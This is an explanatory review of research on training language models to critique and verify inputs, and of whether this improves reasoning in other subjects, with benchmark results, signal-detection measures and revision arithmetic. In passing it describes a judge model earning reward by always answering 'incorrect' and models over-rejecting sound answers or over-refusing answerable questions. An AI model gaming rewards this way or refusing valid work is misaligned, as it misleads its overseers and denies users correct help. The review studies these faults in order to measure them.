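# Does training language models to doubt and critique their inputs improve their general reasoning?

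## What training a model to doubt its inputs means

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. That text is the model's input. It includes a user's question, whatever the model has written so far, and sometimes a document that a search tool fetched or an answer that someone wants checked. Any of this can be wrong. Developers can train a model to find the faults, and since 2025 several research groups have reported that such training improves more than the model's checking. It also seems to make the model better at solving problems, sometimes in subjects that the training didn't cover. The open questions are whether those gains are real and general, and whether the same training makes models reject things that are true.

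*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then trained one version of it only to mark mathematics solutions. This version read a problem and a proposed solution, wrote an analysis, and ended with a 1 for correct or a 0 for incorrect. It earned a reward only when its mark was right. When it then had to solve graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, it got 66.9% right, up from 63.0% before the training in marking. Another version, trained to solve mathematics problems in the ordinary way, dropped to 61.2%.

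On mathematics the two versions scored about the same, 75.9% for the marker and 76.1% for the solver, up from 74.0% before training. The marker's advantage was almost entirely in subjects it had not trained on, which would be surprising if marking were just a narrow skill. Duo and colleagues did not report how often the trained marker rejected correct solutions, so their experiment addresses only half of the question.

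### Four things to doubt, three things to do about it

"Doubt" here means a behavior: the model's output objects to something in its input. Studies train or test this on four kinds of material.

- A candidate answer, as in the example above. In mathematics this is cheap to train, because a program can compare the final answer with a key.
- A user's premise. A question can carry a false assumption ("When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?"), or the user can simply assert something untrue. *GeoContext* (2026) measures how often models that read images confirm a false claim about a location.
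- An outside document or source, such as a web page that a search returned. When the material is false or irrelevant and points to a wrong answer, the usual term is misleading context.
- The model's own earlier text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had small models solve mathematics problems and trained them to judge those same solutions.

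Judging candidate answers, sources and premises may not be a single skill. A model can check a mathematics solution by redoing the steps, but it often can't check a web page about a recent event that way and has to compare the page with other things it has read. Success at judging candidate answers is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model can judge sources or premises, so those abilities need to be tested directly.

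The model can also do different things with the material: judge it, explain what is wrong with it, or write a corrected version. Judging an answer is called verification, and researchers usually use "critique" to mean an explanation of what is wrong. Self-correction means the model revises its own answer without being told whether it was wrong.

Checking a solution's final answer and checking its steps can lead to different verdicts, especially on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (2024), human annotators looked for bad steps in model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. They found at least one in 3.5% of such solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-style problems. A judge that checks only the final answer would pass all of these flawed solutions. *JudgeRLVR* based its labels on final answers, so a model that rejected a solution for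 a bad step would have lost its reward if the final answer was right.

Critiques are harder to supervise, since no simple program can check one. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used critiques written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for training. Wang, Yue and Chen read 50 of them and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. Repair adds another risk, because revision can break right answers (measured by the break rate) as well as fix wrong ones (measured by the fix rate).

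### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that has finished its general training and trains it further on a collection of target texts. Each update raises the probability of the target's next token. The target is usually a good answer to a question. In critique fine-tuning (CFT), the model reads a question *x* and somebody's answer *y*, and the target is a critique *c*, so training maximizes log P(*c* | *x*, *y*). In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of training methods for reasoning, Robert and Qader (2026) write that every token in SFT carries a training signal, but the model practices only on text it did not write and tends to drift once its own writing strays from that sort of text.

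Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a question, a program checks the answer against a known one, and the update makes successful outputs more likely. The reward is accurate but gives little detail, since it is a single number for hundreds of tokens. Many of the studies run RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer is weighted in the update by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

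RLVR can train a model to judge solutions as easily as to write them. The program then compares the model's verdict with a label that records whether the given solution was right. If nine in ten solutions were wrong, the model could get 90% of the available reward by always answering "incorrect" without reading them. Duo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues therefore both trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

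RLVR is on-policy training, meaning that the model learns from its own sampled outputs. When a model is trained to judge solutions, the solutions it reads can also be on-policy or off-policy. In *JudgeRLVR*, the model wrote its own verdicts, but half of the solutions sampled for each problem came from another model, MiMo-7B. Chen and colleagues kept both the verdicts and the solutions on-policy. At each step, the current model wrote eight new solutions per problem, a program labeled them, and the model trained on judging a balanced selection. CFT in its original form is off-policy in both respects, with answers taken from a web dataset and critiques from GPT-4o.

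### The ladder of transfer

Transfer is improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks, in subject, in type, or in both. It comes in degrees. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, sorted their tests for mathematics-trained models into mathematics, other reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning. Splitting the middle group gives a ladder with four rungs, each with its usual benchmarks (standard question sets with an agreed way of scoring):

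1. Harder problems of the same kind. MATH is a collection of competition problems at five levels of difficulty, and most studies test on 500 of them. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes the 2024 set: two papers of 15 problems each, with numerical answers and no options to choose from.
2. Other subjects. GPQA contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198, and *AgentMath* (2025) gives the accuracy of PhD-level experts on it as 65%. MMLU-Pro is a broader multi-subject test, though it includes mathematics.
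3. Other types of task, such as writing code or solving logic puzzles. *Critique-Coder* (2025), for instance, tests a model trained to critique programs on logic puzzles.
4. General abilities. IFEval checks whether a response obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a required format.

A model's place on the ladder depends on its training data, and papers are not always strict about this. GPQA is a fair test of transfer to other subjects if the training was pure mathematics. The dataset behind the original CFT experiments was about 65% mathematics, 8% physics and 4% chemistry, so a gain on GPQA is partly a gain in subjects the model had practiced. The ladder also leaves out the change of task when a model is trained on judging and tested on solving, which occurs even if both use the same mathematics problems. The marker in *JudgeRLVR* changed both task and subject when it moved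 to GPQA.

The easiest benchmark is becoming less useful. Qwen3-30B-A3B already scored 97.4% on the 500 MATH problems after the fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning, before Duo and colleagues began reinforcement learning. That leaves almost no room for a further method to show an improvement.

### Discrimination and false alarms

A model that objects more often will catch more faults, and it will also reject more sound inputs. To tell better judgment from mere suspicion, one needs two numbers. The hit rate *H* is the share of flawed inputs to which the model objects. The false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of sound inputs that it rejects. Signal detection theory turns the pair into a measure of discrimination, *d′*, and a measure of readiness to object, the criterion *c*:

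*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains the formulas by describing an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. *d′* is the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of case, in units of their spread, and *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint. A model with a lower *c* objects more readily.

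Suppose one model objects to 84% of flawed inputs and 16% of sound ones, and another objects to 98% and 52%. Both have a *d′* of about 2, so they tell sound from flawed inputs equally well, but the second has a lower threshold for objecting (*c* is about −1, compared with 0 for the first). On a test made only of flawed inputs, the second model would score 98% and the first 84%. A model that objects to everything would score 100% on such a test without discriminating at all, which is why *GeoContext* drops raw accuracy as a measure for its location claims. Many tests of false premises or misleading documents contain only flawed items, so a high score on them can reflect a low threshold rather than better discrimination.

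Papers define "false alarm" differently. *GeoContext* uses it for a "yes" to a false claim, while *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it for the refusal of a safe request. From here on, it means rejecting something sound. Over-skepticism is the general term for that fault, and over-refusal is the case where a model declines a question it could and should have answered.

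Existing models both approve wrong answers and report errors in correct ones. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a checking error were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong, so the models mostly failed by approving wrong answers. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), three models reported errors in 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of mathematics solutions that human annotators had verified as correct in every step.

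The same experiment shows that a lower false-alarm rate doesn't necessarily mean better checking. False alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points when the context already contained a finished episode of checking and repairing some other solution, compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length. The models had mostly become more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran them on 929 faulty solutions and detected no improvement in telling faulty solutions from correct ones, although their test for such an improvement was less sensitive than their test for a shift in how readily the models called a solution faulty.

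### What a convincing study has to control

When a model's scores rise after training on critiques, the critiques may be the reason. But there are several more ordinary explanations, and each needs its own control.

- The same questions. One set of problems may simply teach more than another. The comparison model should train on the same set, as both versions did in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.
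- The same teacher. A critique from a strong model often shows how to solve the problem, so the student may be learning the teacher's mathematics. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, handled this by having the same seven models write critiques for one group and solutions for the other, all on a single problem.
- The same compute and length of text. Critiques tend to run longer than solutions, which gives the model more tokens to learn from. The original CFT study included a version with shortened critiques for this reason, and it kept most of its lead. Equal numbers of training steps are not quite enough either, because a self-judging model must first generate the answers that it will judge.
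- A baseline trained without critique. Comparison with the untrained model proves little. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids Qwen models on MATH because earlier work had found that they improve there even when the rewards are random. Robert and Qader report that the effect is absent in two other model families, Llama and OLMo, so a replication outside Qwen is worth a lot.

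The baseline should also use the same training method. Huan and colleagues trained one model on the same mathematics questions by SFT and by reinforcement learning, with no critique in either, and the two versions transferred very differently. A study that compares a judge trained by RLVR with a solver trained by SFT can't separate the effect of judging from the effect of the method. *JudgeRLVR* used RLVR for both versions, but they differed in other ways. The judging stage ran for 145 steps and the solving run for 250, and only the judge read solutions by MiMo-7B.

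The scores are also noisy. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for sampling, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the worst instability on the smallest tests. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging does help. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), where each AIME score was the mean of eight attempts per problem, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.0 points. But thirty questions are still a narrow sample of mathematics, and Robert and Qader note that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. GPQA Diamond is larger, but the marker's 3.9-point gain there amounts to only about eight questions.

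The starting score must be measured as carefully as the final one. In the one-problem study, Wang and colleagues first measured their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 27.3% across six mathematics tests, and critique training raised that score by 14.9 points. The gain shrank to 10.0 points when the starting score was 32.2%, which Hochlehnert and colleagues had obtained for the same model under standardized conditions.

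## Theoretical reasons for and against transfer

### Shared knowledge and richer feedback

The simplest argument for transfer is that checking and solving draw on the same knowledge. To find a wrong step in an algebra problem, a model needs to represent what a right step would look like. Training that makes this knowledge easier to use when judging solutions could also make it easier to use when writing them. Models often check an answer by solving the problem themselves. In *S²R* (2025), a study of training models to verify and correct themselves, the models tended to solve the problem again from scratch even when prompted not to.

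Re-solving had the higher overall accuracy in that study, but it isn't clearly better at telling wrong answers from right ones. On first answers to the 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 67% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones when it re-solved the problems. When it examined the given answers without re-solving, it rejected 78% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. The *d′* values are about 1.6 and 1.5, so the two methods discriminated about equally well and differed mainly in how readily the model objected.

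Chen and colleagues found that practice at solving barely improved checking, though it ought to have if the two skills rely on the same knowledge. Shared knowledge makes transfer possible but does not guarantee it in either direction.

A second argument is that critiques carry more information than right-or-wrong labels. A label carries at most one bit. A critique that identifies the first faulty step in a 15-step solution, or reports that there is none, picks one of 16 possibilities, so it carries up to four bits, not counting any explanation. *Critique to Verify* (2025) attributes the difficulty of training verifiers to this limit of labels, because a model can't learn from a label alone why a solution is wrong. A reference solution also contains plenty of information, but it shows one route that works and leaves out the tempting steps that fail.

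This argument suits critique fine-tuning better than it suits *JudgeRLVR*, where the marker had to work out for itself why solutions failed.

### Faults that recur across subjects

Some errors are specific to one subject, such as using the wrong formula for a volume, but a model can overlook a constraint or make an unjustified assumption in any subject. If critique training teaches a model to look for these more general errors, it should also help in subjects that the training didn't include.

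Wu, He and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this idea in *CRITICL*, using only prompting and changing no weights. They collected wrong answers from small models and had GPT-4o-mini label the type of failure (such as "logical step skipping") and write a critique. A larger model then saw up to five of these critiqued failures before answering a new question. They built one bank of critiques from mathematics problems and another from GPQA, and tried each bank on both subjects.

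| Accuracy (%) | Five correct examples, no critiques | Critiques from the other subject | Critiques from the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of MATH and the AMC 2023 competition) | 56.3 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| GPQA | 68.6 | 72.6 | 74.4 |

Critiques from the other subject kept roughly 60% of the gain on mathematics and 70% on GPQA. Faults shared between the subjects may not explain all of that. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the failure labels, so that the critiques no longer matched the model's typical mistakes, the model still averaged 57.3% on mathematics, which keeps about half of the cross-subject gain. The other half is one percentage point and could be noise, because half of the average comes from a competition where the 95% confidence interval for a single score is nearly five points either side.

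Wu and colleagues suggest that incorrect assumptions, missing constraints and skipped steps carry over between subjects, while misapplied formulas don't. This is plausible, but they swapped whole banks of critiques rather than testing each type of fault separately.

They also found that the pattern of failures depends on the model family. The frequency ranking of failures in small Qwen models closely matched the ranking in Qwen2.5-72B (rank correlation 0.91), but the match was much looser for small Llama models (0.46). Critiques of another family's mistakes may therefore cover many errors the student seldom makes, which is a reason to use critiques of the student's own answers.

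Models' internal activations also provide some evidence. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into four models' reasoning about grade-school problems. The models often still reached the right final answer. Phan and colleagues subtracted the average activations in ordinary runs from the average during these recoveries and called the difference a critique vector. They could then add this vector to a model's activations while the model worked on another task.

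Adding the vector raised the detection of faulty solutions on ProcessBench by about 5 percentage points. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers several kinds of logical reasoning, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 52% to 56%. So a vector derived from arithmetic errors helped to find errors in other kinds of reasoning, although Qwen3-4B also accepted somewhat fewer correct solutions. The effect on solving problems was smaller. On AIME 2024, two models each solved one more question out of 30, and two others did not improve. Phan and colleagues suspect that errors on AIME come from missing knowledge, which self-checking would not supply.

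### What a model might learn instead

Critiques have a recognizable form, in which they restate the solution, comment on each step and finish with a verdict. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token of the critique, so the model can lower its training loss a good deal by learning this form while still missing the error in the solution. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes something similar in critics trained on another model's preferences between pairs of critiques. These critics wrote fuller analyses, but their suggestions tended to be vague, and they occasionally criticized the wrong thing.

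Skill at finding faults may not lead to better answers. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected only 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Models can also correct faults they fail to identify. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025), models failed to identify the stereotype when asked in at least a third of the cases where they had successfully removed it from their answer. These results are evidence against the strong form of the shared-knowledge argument, because detection and repair should rise and fall together if they depend on the same knowledge.

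A model could also learn incidental features of the flawed examples. If most of the wrong solutions come from a weaker model, a judge can earn reward by recognizing that model's style. A question's format might be enough to trigger a rebuttal. Artificial errors pose a related risk because they can be easier to notice than natural ones. The DeepSeek-R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested silently recovered from inserted errors in 55% to 78% of grade-school problems. When the 8-billion-parameter version made its own mistakes on such problems, its final answer corrected them only about one time in nine.

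Finally, a model may learn a rate of objection. Suppose a checker objects to 80% of wrong inputs and 10% of sound ones. The share of its objections that are justified depends on π, the share of inputs that are wrong:

justified share = 0.8π / [0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)]

When half of the inputs are wrong, 89% of the checker's objections are justified. When 5% are wrong, only 30% of its objections are justified, because out of 1,000 inputs it objects to 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Its verdicts are then right 89.5% of the time, compared with 95% if it never objected.

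A judge trained on equal numbers of sound and flawed solutions earns the most reward by objecting whenever the evidence is even slightly more likely if the solution is flawed than if it is sound. If only 5% of inputs are flawed, the most accurate policy is to object only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely if the solution is flawed. A judge that keeps its training threshold in ordinary use will therefore object far too often, even if it can still tell flawed solutions from sound ones as well as before.

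### What the theorems assume

The main formal results in this area are about when checking helps on the task at hand, not about transfer between tasks, and their assumptions are fairly strong.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, analyze a model that writes several answers, scores them and then trains on the better ones. Let *J* be the expected quality of a model's answers. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from reweighting the answers of a model *f* by the scores of a verifier *g*:

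gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

For a single question, the gap equals the covariance between an answer's weight and its true quality, divided by the average weight. The gap is therefore positive if weight and quality correlate positively on every question, the condition Song and colleagues give. If the model then learns to reproduce the reweighted answers to within an error ε, it improves by at least the gap minus ε.

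For a yes-or-no verifier, the condition is that it objects to a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. If half of a model's answers are right, and a checker objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, then 82% of the answers it lets through are right. Filtering with even a mediocre verifier improves the average, provided that the model's answers vary in quality.

Some models fail the condition. Song and colleagues found that nearly all scoring methods gave no positive gap for Llama-2 7B and the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, and that in larger models the gap shrank to zero within a few rounds of self-training. They also considered whether a model might end up better than its filtered data, for instance because mastering easy problems helps with hard ones, but the only such improvement they saw came from better formatting. This is mild evidence against spontaneous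 transfer, though these models were trained on filtered answers rather than critiques or verdicts.

How many examples does it take to learn a verifier in the first place? Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, assume a finite set of *K* candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The training solutions are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each faulty one comes with a label for its first faulty step. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is then enough to have

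*m* = (1/ε) [ln *K* + ln(1/δ)]

labeled solutions. With a million candidates, 5% error and 99% confidence, this comes to about 370. However, the guarantee covers only new solutions from the same distribution. It can lapse as soon as a model reads the verifier's objection, changes a step and resubmits. Moving to another subject would be a much bigger change.

Balcan and colleagues also prove a stronger result: for most problems, the verifier accepts no faulty solution, wherever the solution came from. The problems must still come from the training distribution. The proof also requires a finite set of possible reasoning steps and a "gold standard" reasoner that supplies every solution the verifier should accept. The verifier rejects valid solutions that this reasoner wouldn't produce.

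One of their remarks comes close to addressing whether a model that can check solutions can also find them. Suppose each problem has exactly one accepted solution and the verifier rejects the first step that departs from it. Anyone with this verifier can build the solution one step at a time, trying possible next steps until one passes. This is efficient when there are few possible next steps, and checking and solving are then equivalent.

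The equivalence does not hold when the verifier judges only complete solutions. Balcan and colleagues give the example of Unique-SAT, the problem of finding the only assignment of true-or-false values that satisfies a logical formula. Checking an assignment is quick, but no efficient method finds one for every such formula, under the standard assumption that RP ≠ NP (roughly, that randomness doesn't make the hardest search problems easy). Judges trained on one verdict per solution look more like this case. Even where the equivalence holds, the solutions come from a search that repeatedly calls the verifier, so training on verdicts doesn't necessarily make the model itself a better solver.

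Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, study a different mechanism, in which a model uses earlier answers and their scores in its context to write a new answer while its weights stay fixed. They prove that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can use the scores to perform a step of gradient descent on a ranking objective. For *N* scored answers, the construction needs *N* − 1 layers of three attention heads each. The proof assumes that the task is linear regression, that all the answers respond to one query, and that no two scores are equal. It shows that suitable weights exist but does not show whether ordinary training would find them.

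In this account the scores act as supervision, so bad critiques should do the same damage as bad labels. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data by replacing scores with random numbers. On a test of social bias, language models benefited from up to three rounds of correction with accurate critiques, but began to get worse after about one round with their own critiques. A 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model couldn't correct itself even with accurate critiques, so using a critique seems to require some ability in itself.

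### When revision helps

Filtering discards suspect answers, whereas revision replaces them. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *b* the break rate and *f* the fix rate. The right answers after revision are the ones that were right and survived, *a*(1 − *b*), plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − *a*)*f*:

accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Take *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.3. The result is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, a loss of two points, even though the model fixes wrong answers at three times the rate at which it breaks right ones. There are simply four times as many right answers to break. Revision helps only if

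*f* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × *b*

For accuracy to rise, the fix rate has to be more than four times the break rate when the model is 80% accurate, and more than 19 times when it is 95% accurate. A model that is 95% accurate and breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) also separated keeping right answers from fixing wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the equation is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of questions scored by the same rule before and after, but the two rates are specific to a setup rather than fixed properties of a model. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing Mistral's worked solutions. It fixed 32 of 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of 419 right answers to wrong ones, and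 its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions instead, it fixed 263 of 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to work out how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. Reitich reexamined a well-known result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 grade-school problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Those scores are consistent with GPT-4 breaking 8 right answers and fixing none of its nine wrong ones, breaking 17 and fixing all nine, or anything in between.

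If a model revises repeatedly at constant rates, its accuracy approaches *f*/(*f* + *b*), as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives for individual questions. With the rates above, this limit is 75%, so accuracy falls toward 75% if it starts at 80% and rises toward it if it starts at 50%. Constant rates are an optimistic assumption, though, because *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models got worse from round to round at recognizing the correct answers still under review.

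The formula also connects revision with false alarms. If a model revises only the answers it objects to, its break rate can't exceed its false-alarm rate, and its fix rate can't exceed its hit rate. If the earlier checker, with its 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate, starts at 80% accuracy and spoils every right answer it revises, it must fix more than half of the wrong answers it catches to raise its accuracy. This may be part of why the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no successful self-correction on general tasks from prompting alone, and more success where models had reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning.

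### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Higher scores after critique training are compatible with nearly all of these accounts, so more specific observations would help tell them apart. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) makes the same point about single revisions, where a better final answer doesn't establish that the critique caused the improvement.

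- Train one group of models on critiques that belong to a different answer to the same problem. If these models improve as much as a group with matching critiques, diagnosis isn't what helped. The form of the critiques, or the mathematics they contain, would be a better explanation.
- Compare verdicts alone with verdicts plus explanations, using the same problems and the same training method. The argument from richer feedback predicts a clear advantage for explanations. The shared-knowledge argument doesn't need one.
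- Measure *d′* on unfamiliar material, and vary the share of wrong inputs. Better judgment should raise it, and a mere habit of objecting should not.
- Test judges on correct solutions by a weak model and wrong solutions by a strong one. A judge that relies on style will do badly on both.
- Sort the remaining errors in a new subject by type. If recurring faults explain the transfer, overlooked constraints and unjustified assumptions should become rarer, while subject-specific mistakes such as misapplied formulas should hardly change.

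For revision, the useful evidence is how the model responds to bad proposed changes. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) trained a generator and a verifier together and sorted their exchanges by outcome. Cases in which a faulty proposal passed without correction fell from 55.3% to 37.2%. The generator also became better at keeping its original answer when both that answer and the suggested revision were wrong. This doesn't improve accuracy, but a model that had only learned to revise whenever the verifier objected would have accepted the bad revision.

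## Experiments that train models to write critiques

### Critique fine-tuning

The best-known experiment is the original study of critique fine-tuning by Wang, Yue and Chen. They took 50,000 questions with unverified answers from WebInstruct, a dataset drawn from educational and quiz websites and cleaned up by language models. GPT-4o wrote a short critique of each answer, ending with a verdict of right or wrong. It judged about 56% of the answers correct.

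One question asks how mitosis helps to maintain life. The answer covers growth, tissue repair and cell replacement, but wrongly adds that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique points out that a different process, meiosis, produces them, and marks the answer wrong.

The student model trained on these critiques for one pass through the data, in batches of 512, or about 100 updates. This took an hour on eight H100 processors. At test time the model wrote no critiques. It was given a question and told to reason step by step to an answer. Fine-tuning had trained it only to critique, so any improvement had to carry over from critiquing to solving.

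Wang, Yue and Chen trained base models, which have been through general training on text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. For comparison, they also trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 50,000 WebInstruct answers, on 50,000 answers that GPT-4o had approved, and on 50,000 answers that GPT-4o wrote.

| Average on six mathematics tests (%) | Before training | SFT, original answers | SFT, approved answers | SFT, GPT-4o's answers | CFT |
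|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) beat the best version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points on the three models. On all three, CFT also beat SFT on GPT-4o's own answers, which is the fairest comparison because both methods use the same questions and the same teacher.

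Some of the tests are small. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered two more questions correctly on AIME 2024, and two more on AMC 2023, after CFT than after SFT on GPT-4o's answers. About two fifths of CFT's average lead comes from one test, Minerva-Math, where CFT scored 42.3% and SFT scored 25.7%.

The same CFT model also improved outside competition mathematics. Its score rose from 31.0% to 39.4% on GPQA, from 39.3% to 47.5% on MMLU-Pro, and from 37.4% to 40.4% on TheoremQA, which tests the ability to apply theorems. On IFEval it rose from 26.6% to 33.5%, slightly above the best SFT version's 32.8%. CFT's lead over the best SFT version was larger on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of general conversation, at 6.49 to 5.41.

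### How well the design holds up

The mathematics result is fairly solid. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) retested the released CFT model and got an average of 48.9% on five of the six tests, close to the 50.2% that Wang, Yue and Chen had reported. The version with shortened critiques still averaged 55.2%, compared with 50.4% for SFT.

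Wang, Yue and Chen used MATH-500 to decide which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to keep, and then reported scores on the same problems. This flaw doesn't matter much, because removing the MATH column only reduces the lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 6.7 points to 6.6.

The choice of teacher model matters more. The average fell from 57.1% to 52.0% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques instead of the stronger GPT-4o. Wang, Yue and Chen compare the 52.0% with the 40.4% from SFT on approved answers, but SFT on GPT-4o's answers reached 50.4%. The 5.1-point drop is nearly as large as the 6.7-point gap between training on GPT-4o's critiques and training on its answers.

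The quality of the answers in the dataset also affects CFT's lead over SFT. With WebInstruct, CFT scored 22 points higher than SFT that used the original answers, largely because SFT trained the model to imitate wrong answers. With NuminaMath, a set of math problems with better solutions, CFT led by 5.9 points (53.2% to 47.3%).

CFT worked even though roughly a fifth of the sampled critiques had errors. In one, GPT-4o said a sound explanation was on the right track but could be clearer, then marked it wrong. Another approved an algebra mistake. If training on these critiques still beats training on GPT-4o's solutions, accurate diagnosis can't be the only thing that helps. Critiques that mark sound answers wrong also raise a concern about over-skepticism, because they directly train a model to reject such answers.

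The evidence for transfer to other subjects is much weaker than the evidence on mathematics. Wang, Yue and Chen didn't report GPQA, TheoremQA or MMLU-Pro scores for their SFT versions. On these benchmarks, they compared CFT only with the untrained model and with models other developers had trained on different data, so critiques may have done no better than ordinary solutions would have. The training data also included physics and chemistry. They trained some models on critiques of purely mathematical datasets, but tested those only on mathematics.

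In a final experiment, the trained model critiqued its own answers and tried again if it found a fault. This mostly lowered accuracy. At a low sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), accuracy on MATH was 78.8% for direct answers, 77.2% when the model solved and critiqued in one pass, and 77.9% when it critiqued in a separate step. On Minerva-Math, the order was the same at low temperatures, but self-critique was very slightly ahead at the highest temperature.

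The model approved wrong answers and rejected correct ones, sometimes on the same question. When asked how many pairings are possible with four bowls and four glasses, it once answered one and approved that answer. Another time it correctly answered 16 but then rejected its answer because of an assumption the solution hadn't made. Wang, Yue and Chen didn't count how often each kind of mistake occurred, so the original CFT model's false-alarm rate is unknown.

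### Critiques of a single problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues trained models on critiques of solutions to a single problem, which shouldn't be enough if critiques help by teaching mathematics. Ten open-weight models each wrote ten solutions to a problem about wind pressure on a sail, and seven commercial models critiqued all 100 solutions. Filtering left 600 critiques, and the SFT comparison used 600 correct solutions by the same seven commercial models.

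| Average on six mathematics tests (%) | Before training | SFT, one problem | CFT, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 36.0 |

All four models improved with CFT and got worse with SFT. SFT on 40,900 different problems brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to only 28.9%. One problem can't contain much new mathematics, so the critiques were presumably drawing out abilities that the models already had. In earlier work, reinforcement learning on the same problem had brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 40.2%, which supports this explanation. The experiments with random rewards showed that Qwen mathematics models are easy to improve, so the 4.2-point gain for Llama is probably a better guide to what critiques add.

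The SFT comparison isn't perfect. Six hundred correct solutions to one problem all reach the same answer, while critiques of 100 different attempts cover many errors and approaches. When all the attempts came from a single model, the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped from 42.2% to 37.6% or 38.7%, depending on which model wrote them. Variety therefore explains some, but far from all, of the advantage of training on critiques. The teacher models were also instructed to supply the correct solution whenever they found an error, so many of the critiques contained solutions.

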